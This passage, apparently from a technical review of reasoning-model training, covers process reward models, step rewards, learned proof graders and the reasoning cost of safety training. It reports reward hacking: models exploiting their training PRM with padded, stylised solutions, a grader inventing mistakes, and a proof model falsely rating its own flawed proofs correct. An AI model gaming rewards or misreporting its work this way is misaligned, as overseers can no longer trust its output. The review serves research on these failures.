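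$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose an error in 8 × 12 lowers $p$ to 0.1. If the next step redoes the multiplication, with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $p$ rises back to about 0.82. The last value of $p$ depends on all the earlier ones, so a label on the final answer also trains the estimates for earlier steps. The PRM can therefore learn from plentiful answer labels as well as scarce human ones.

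This PRM raised the six-benchmark average to 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for GRPO alone, when it was used only on groups where every solution failed, as in VeriGate. The whole gain came from AIME, where the score rose from 23.3% to 38.9%, while the other five scores fell slightly in total. In another test, a version trained only on human step labels averaged 59.8% and one trained only on answer labels averaged 61.6%, so answer labels were more useful even for training a step scorer.

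### Checking steps without a learned scorer

If the weakness lies in the PRM, exact step labels should do better. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, came close to testing this. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO. The step reward was the share of the model's calculations that a program could match to the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions far longer than the reference. They combined this with a reward for the final answer, in different proportions.

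| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Rewarding only the steps beat rewarding only the final answer by ten points. Gan and colleagues' PRM gained more than that on AIME, but only 2.4 points on average over six benchmarks. The ten-point gain may be partly because the model is weak. It probably often fails every attempt at a problem, and then it can learn only from partial credit. The step reward also uses more information, since it requires a full worked solution for every problem. Each condition was run only once, and the dip at 10% suggests that chance or some interaction between the rewards affected the results.

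Higher accuracy didn't bring tidier reasoning. On 45 test questions, the model trained only on steps wrote a logically well-formed solution 22% of the time, compared with 40% for the model trained on final answers and 56% before any training. Its solutions rambled, repeated steps and contradicted themselves. The reward was for matching individual calculations and didn't require them to form an argument. A model trained with a tenth of the reward weight on the final answer wrote well-formed solutions 60% of the time.

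### When a PRM is another preference judge

Step labels record correctness rather than preference, which removes one source of bias. But a process reward model (PRM) still has to generalise from those labels, and it can learn features that tend to accompany correct steps instead of correctness itself. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates PRMs as easier to exploit than checked answers, especially through length, but better at guiding a search. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites evidence that PRMs often rely on shallow signs of consistency.

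Agrawal and colleagues show how closely the result can resemble preference training gone wrong. They scored the trained models' solutions with the PRM used in training and with a second, independent one:

| Training reward | PRM used in training | Independent PRM | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores multiplied into one reward | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

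The first model got high scores from the PRM it was trained against but almost never from the other, and its answers were correct no more often. The reward was meant to improve its reasoning but instead taught it a style of long solutions with neat numbered steps and overused stock words.

The independent PRM scored VeriGate's solutions higher, which the researchers take as a sign of better reasoning. But the solutions weren't correct more often, so the higher scores mainly show that VeriGate exploited its own PRM less.

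Step rewards therefore help most when the final answer gives no guidance, either because every attempt fails or because bad reasoning can still reach a right answer. They require exact step checks or a process reward model (PRM) that can assess the mathematics. If the solver already succeeds sometimes and the answer check is sound, rewarding the final answer alone provides most of the benefit. Replacing that check with a PRM brings back the faults of a preference-trained reward model.

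### Proofs

A proof task already states the conclusion, so there is no final answer to check and the reward has to depend on the argument itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that training on final answers doesn't carry over well to proofs, because models trained that way still write invalid proofs and often accept invalid proofs as correct.

They built a grader instead. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, or 0 for fatally flawed. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write a critique of each proof and predict its score. The reward was one minus the absolute difference between the predicted score and the mathematicians' score.

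Under that reward, the grader could invent a mistake in a flawed proof and still receive the full reward if it gave the right score. The researchers therefore trained a second grader to check whether the mistakes named in a critique were real and justified the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second's mark. The average quality of the critiques, as marked by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first grader's scores stayed as accurate as before.

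The grader's score then became the reward for a model that writes proofs, trained with GRPO. When this model had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the grader could easily find flaws. So its reward also covered the self-assessment:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

If the model writes a fatally flawed proof but marks it as 0 and gives a sound critique, it receives a reward of 0.24. It receives nothing if it marks the same proof as complete, and 1 for a complete proof with an accurate assessment. The model therefore gets the highest reward by finding and repairing its mistakes before it finishes.

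A fixed grader would fall behind as the proofs improved, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining it. To get new labels, they had it criticise each proof many times and had the second grader confirm the objections. If one critique finds a subtle flaw 30% of the time, at least one of eight independent critiques finds it 94% of the time. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels entirely replaced the mathematicians' labels.

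With a large search at test time, the model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the grader used to train the model. The paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own grader marked the proofs.

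This learned judge gives one score for the whole proof, so it counts as an outcome reward even though it examines every step. It avoided the usual faults, but this took considerable resources: expert labels for correctness, a grader that reasons before it scores, a second grader to check the first, and repeated retraining. The need for retraining had put DeepSeek off learned rewards for R1. Shao and colleagues didn't run the full training with a simpler grader, so it isn't clear how much each of these measures contributed to the final results.

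A proof checker such as Lean removes the need for a learned judge. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. A single pass-or-fail reward at the end therefore depends on every step, so a lucky answer with bad reasoning can't earn it. The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. A model that also translates the problem could earn the reward by proving something easier, so a person or a learned judge has to guard against that.

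## Does safety training reduce reasoning ability?

Later training can damage a model's existing ability to reason. Preference training might therefore improve reasoning less than style partly because it interferes with reasoning skills the model already had. If so, developers could narrow the gap by protecting those skills during preference training.

### The alignment tax

The idea goes back to the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in which OpenAI reported that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at several standard language tests. OpenAI called this loss an "alignment tax". The tests included SQuAD and DROP, where the model answers questions about a passage; HellaSwag, where it chooses the most likely continuation of a text; and French-to-English translation. DROP is the closest of these to multi-step reasoning, because many of its questions require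 counting or adding up figures from the passage.

OpenAI reduced the tax by continuing some pretraining during RLHF. In simplified form, the objective became

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; J_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta) \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

where $J_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the usual RLHF objective, $z$ is a piece of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term. That term falls whenever the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The change greatly reduced the losses, and raters liked the model's answers just as much. RLHF already had a KL penalty, but it measures changes only in the model's answers to the training prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts don't use.

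### A thousand safety examples

GPT-3 could do little long reasoning to begin with, so safety training had little to reduce. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a model that could do much more, s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained on worked reasoning. They used SFT to train it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. In SafeChain, each answer includes a long chain of reasoning about the request. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.

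The researchers tested reasoning with AIME 2024, 500 MATH problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They also asked 1,000 harmful questions and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH | Reasoning average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
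| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |

Huang and colleagues report that the model's average reasoning score fell by 7.09% with SafeChain and 30.91% with DirectRefusal, but these are percentage points. Relative to the starting score of 63.40, the losses are 11% and 49%. After DirectRefusal, the model reasoned worse than the original Qwen model. The AIME results are noisy, since SafeChain's ten-point drop amounts to only three problems, but chance can't explain DirectRefusal's drop from 91.6 to 48.8 on 500 MATH problems.

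The study doesn't test why the short refusals did more harm. One likely reason is that every DirectRefusal example ends the reasoning after one line. The model sees this 5,000 times in training, with no examples that need more thought, so it may learn to think briefly about everything. Training on SafeChain at least keeps the model reasoning at length. The length of the model's answers to mathematics problems would help settle this, but Huang and colleagues don't report it.

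Two other reasoning models also lost about 15 points on GPQA with DirectRefusal. SafeChain's effect varied more. A model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 lost only one point, perhaps because SafeChain's answers, written by a related DeepSeek model, resembled its own. The LIMO model fell from 49.5 to 41.4 on GPQA, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The training examples themselves can therefore damage reasoning even when they don't make a model safer.

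Reasoning training had also made the Qwen model less safe, raising its rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. A model can apparently lose one skill when developers train it only on another.

All the safety training in this study was SFT, and Huang and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may behave differently. DeepSeek-R1's final training stage, for example, included preference and safety rewards, and the model's AIME score still rose slightly.

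### Preference training after RLVR

The Korean company NAVER trained its reasoning model HyperCLOVA X THINK with SFT, then RLVR, then RLHF. According to the company's report, *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), RLHF slightly reduced the reasoning ability that RLVR had built up. The report gives no figures for the drop.

The reward model scored only the final response, not the reasoning before it, so it can't have directly penalized good reasoning. The KL penalty may be part of the cause, although NAVER doesn't suggest this. NAVER used no KL penalty during RLVR, but during RLHF it used a fairly strong one that kept the model close to the SFT version from before RLVR. This could have pulled the model back towards its earlier, weaker reasoning.

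NAVER's solution was to run RLVR and RLHF together, with both kinds of problem in every batch. It reports that this kept the gains from both methods. The approach resembles OpenAI's use of pretraining text, except that the added data trains the model's reasoning directly.

NAVER says that the developers of Qwen3 saw a similar pattern, but their figures only partly support this. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, tested Qwen3-32B after each of its last three training stages. The first was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second, called thinking mode fusion, taught the model to answer with or without a chain of reasoning. As *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains, this stage is fine-tuning on a mixture of both kinds of answer. The last stage was reinforcement learning on general tasks. These are the scores when the model reasons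 before answering:

| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After thinking mode fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |

AIME scores fell by 2.4 points, 1.9 of them during fine-tuning, before the model received any preference rewards. On LiveCodeBench and GPQA, more of the decline came in the final stage, though GPQA scores ended only 0.4 points below where they started. That stage combined a preference-trained reward model with automatic checks and comparisons with reference answers, so it wasn't purely RLHF. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills. They accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

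### Safety training with little or no loss

Several later studies improved safety with little loss of reasoning ability. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on two reasoning models. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary reward model that did best on RewardBench 2, so the reinforcement learning was RLHF on safety prompts. The paper also tested CPO, a preference method that trains on a fixed dataset.

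In the table, the safety score is the share of risky requests that the model refused on AIR-Bench, a test based on government regulations and company policies. The reasoning score is the model's average score on GPQA, MATH and two years of AIME.

| Safety training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: safety | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: reasoning | Qwen3-8B: safety | Qwen3-8B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 54.5 | 40% | 67.7 |
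| SFT on SafeChain | 25% | 52.7 | 29% | 64.7 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 41% | 50.6 | 43% | 59.9 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 41% | 52.0 | 55% | 64.9 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 59% | 54.5 | 51% | 68.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1's prompts | 66% | 55.9 | 58% | 68.5 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best safety and reasoning scores for both models, but the choice of data affected reasoning even more than the training method did. SFT on STAR-1, a small and carefully filtered dataset, didn't lower the average reasoning score for either model, while SFT on R2D-R1 lowered Qwen3-8B's by almost eight points. Safety training therefore doesn't have to reduce reasoning ability, whether it uses SFT or preference rewards.

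Fu and colleagues compared three methods, all using SafeChain's prompts, to study whose answers a model should learn from. The first trains the model on answers written by another model. The second, ThinkSafe, has the model write safe answers under a special instruction, then uses SFT on that fixed set. The third, their own on-policy method, trains the model to match a copy of itself that is given safety instructions. The table averages their results over five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

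| Safety training | Safety score | Mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) | Science (GPQA) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 87.6 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| SFT on another model's answers | 74.5 | 82.4 | 35.9 | 59.1 |
| SFT on the model's own answers | 85.7 | 83.3 | 35.6 | 60.9 |
| On-policy matching | 89.7 | 84.5 | 40.1 | 65.0 |

The on-policy method almost eliminated the average loss across all the tests, but only because coding improved. Both mathematics scores fell for all five models. Qwen3-8B lost less than a point on each, but the smallest model dropped from 75.7 to 64.1 on MATH. Larger models seem to withstand this kind of training better, although five models are too few to be sure.

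Sun and colleagues, whose four-part safety reward changed reasoning as well as final answers, added two protections. First, they mixed mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems into the safety training. Second, they adjusted any safety update that conflicted with reasoning. If $g_s$ and $g_r$ are the gradients for safety and reasoning, the corrected safety gradient is

$$g_s^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} g_s - \dfrac{g_s \cdot g_r}{g_r \cdot g_r}\; g_r & \text{if } g_s \cdot g_r < 0 \\ g_s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

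The inner product $g_s \cdot g_r$ is negative when the two gradients oppose each other. In a model with two parameters, suppose $g_r = (0, 1)$ and $g_s = (3, -1)$. The safety update would undo progress on reasoning in the second parameter. The correction turns $g_s$ into $(3, 0)$, which keeps the change to the first parameter and removes the conflicting part. If the inner product is zero or positive, the safety gradient stays the same. The correction protects reasoning only for small steps and only to the extent that the sampled problems represent reasoning in general.

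The next table compares three models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, before and after this training. The second average covers mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

| Model size | Average of eight safety scores | Average of five general scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 → 82.7 | 45.9 → 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.8 → 94.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 |

(Sun and colleagues print 65.8 as the 14B model's starting safety average, but its eight scores average 60.8.)

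Safety rose sharply and the average general scores barely changed, but some individual scores fell. The 7B model, for example, dropped from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench. Removing either the mixed-in reasoning problems or the gradient correction lowered that model's MATH score from 93.1 to 90.6 without making it safer.

Mixing in reasoning problems also makes the safety tax harder to measure. Sun and colleagues define the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. If the safety updates lower a model's score by three points and the added mathematics practice raises it by three, the tax is zero. That is good enough for a developer, but it doesn't show that the safety updates left reasoning ability intact.

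A narrower method needs no reasoning data. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a copy of a model refuse everything by adding a fixed "refusal direction" to its internal activity. They then used 100 harmful prompts to train the original model to match only the copy's probabilities for 50 tokens associated with refusal. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 4.6% to 1.5%. The GSM8K score rose from 70.4 to 72.7, and the MATH score changed by no more than half a point.

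Their comparison also included DPO on an equal mix of helpfulness and safety preferences. In all four models they tested, this raised arithmetic scores on GSM8K by 1.9 to 6.8 points and lowered chat scores on AlpacaEval by 13 to 37 points, the opposite of the usual pattern. This training also made two of the models less safe.

### Why a model's own answers may do less damage

SFT on another writer's answers changes many things that have nothing to do with safety. Suppose a model opens 60% of its answers with "Okay" and 40% with "First", but all the safety examples open with "First". SFT pushes the model towards "First" every time, and towards the writer's vocabulary, sentence length and way of reasoning. Any of these changes could also affect mathematics, because the same network handles both safety and mathematics.

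Training on the model's own fresh answers avoids most of this. If a model simply imitated them, the average update would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to one. The model would stay where it was, on average. Reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's contribution by its advantage, so the average update depends only on how answers differ in reward. If refusals that open with "Okay" and "First" earn the same reward, training doesn't favour either opening. Fu and colleagues' method has a similar property, since positions where the model already agrees with the instructed copy contribute almost nothing to the update.

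Jia, Baracaldo and Liu measured the model's entropy at words such as "wait" and "but", where its reasoning may change direction. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its predictions over more possible next tokens. On AIME problems, average entropy at these words was 3.12 for the original model, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after SFT on STAR-1. They argue that SFT harmed the model's performance by making it explore fewer lines of reasoning. But the same SFT model scored slightly higher than the original on AIME 2024, 46.9 against 46.3.

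On-policy safety training doesn't always preserve a model's other abilities either. When Sun and colleagues trained the 7B model with a single safety reward, its general average fell from 65.5 to 61.8 with GRPO and to 62.1 with PPO. Both algorithms train on the model's own answers, but the reward still changes the network's parameters, and a batch of harmful requests doesn't test whether those changes affect mathematics.

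### Lost ability or missing gain?

Interference can explain only part of the gap between gains in style and gains in reasoning. In Tülu 3 405B, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 19.4 points and lowered MATH by 3.5. If one treats points on the two tests as comparable, the gap is 22.9 points, and the MATH loss is about 15% of it. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3 8B, DPO raised instruction following by 7.8 points and lowered reasoning by 2.4, so the reasoning loss is about 24% of the gap.

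These shares could be too low, because interference can cancel out gains. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, removing either protection lowered the MATH score by about 2.5 points. But even a loss of several points wouldn't explain the widest gaps. The preference stage improved Apertus 1.5 70B by 25.9 points on chat and 4.8 on mathematics, so interference would have had to cancel out another 21 points of mathematical improvement to explain the difference.

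Many of the older experiments found no loss in reasoning ability. GPT-4 answered the same number of mathematics and statistics questions correctly before and after RLHF, and the best preference dataset for Tülu 2 raised its reasoning score by three points. Interference from safety training matters more for models that already reason at length, especially when the new examples train them to stop after one line.
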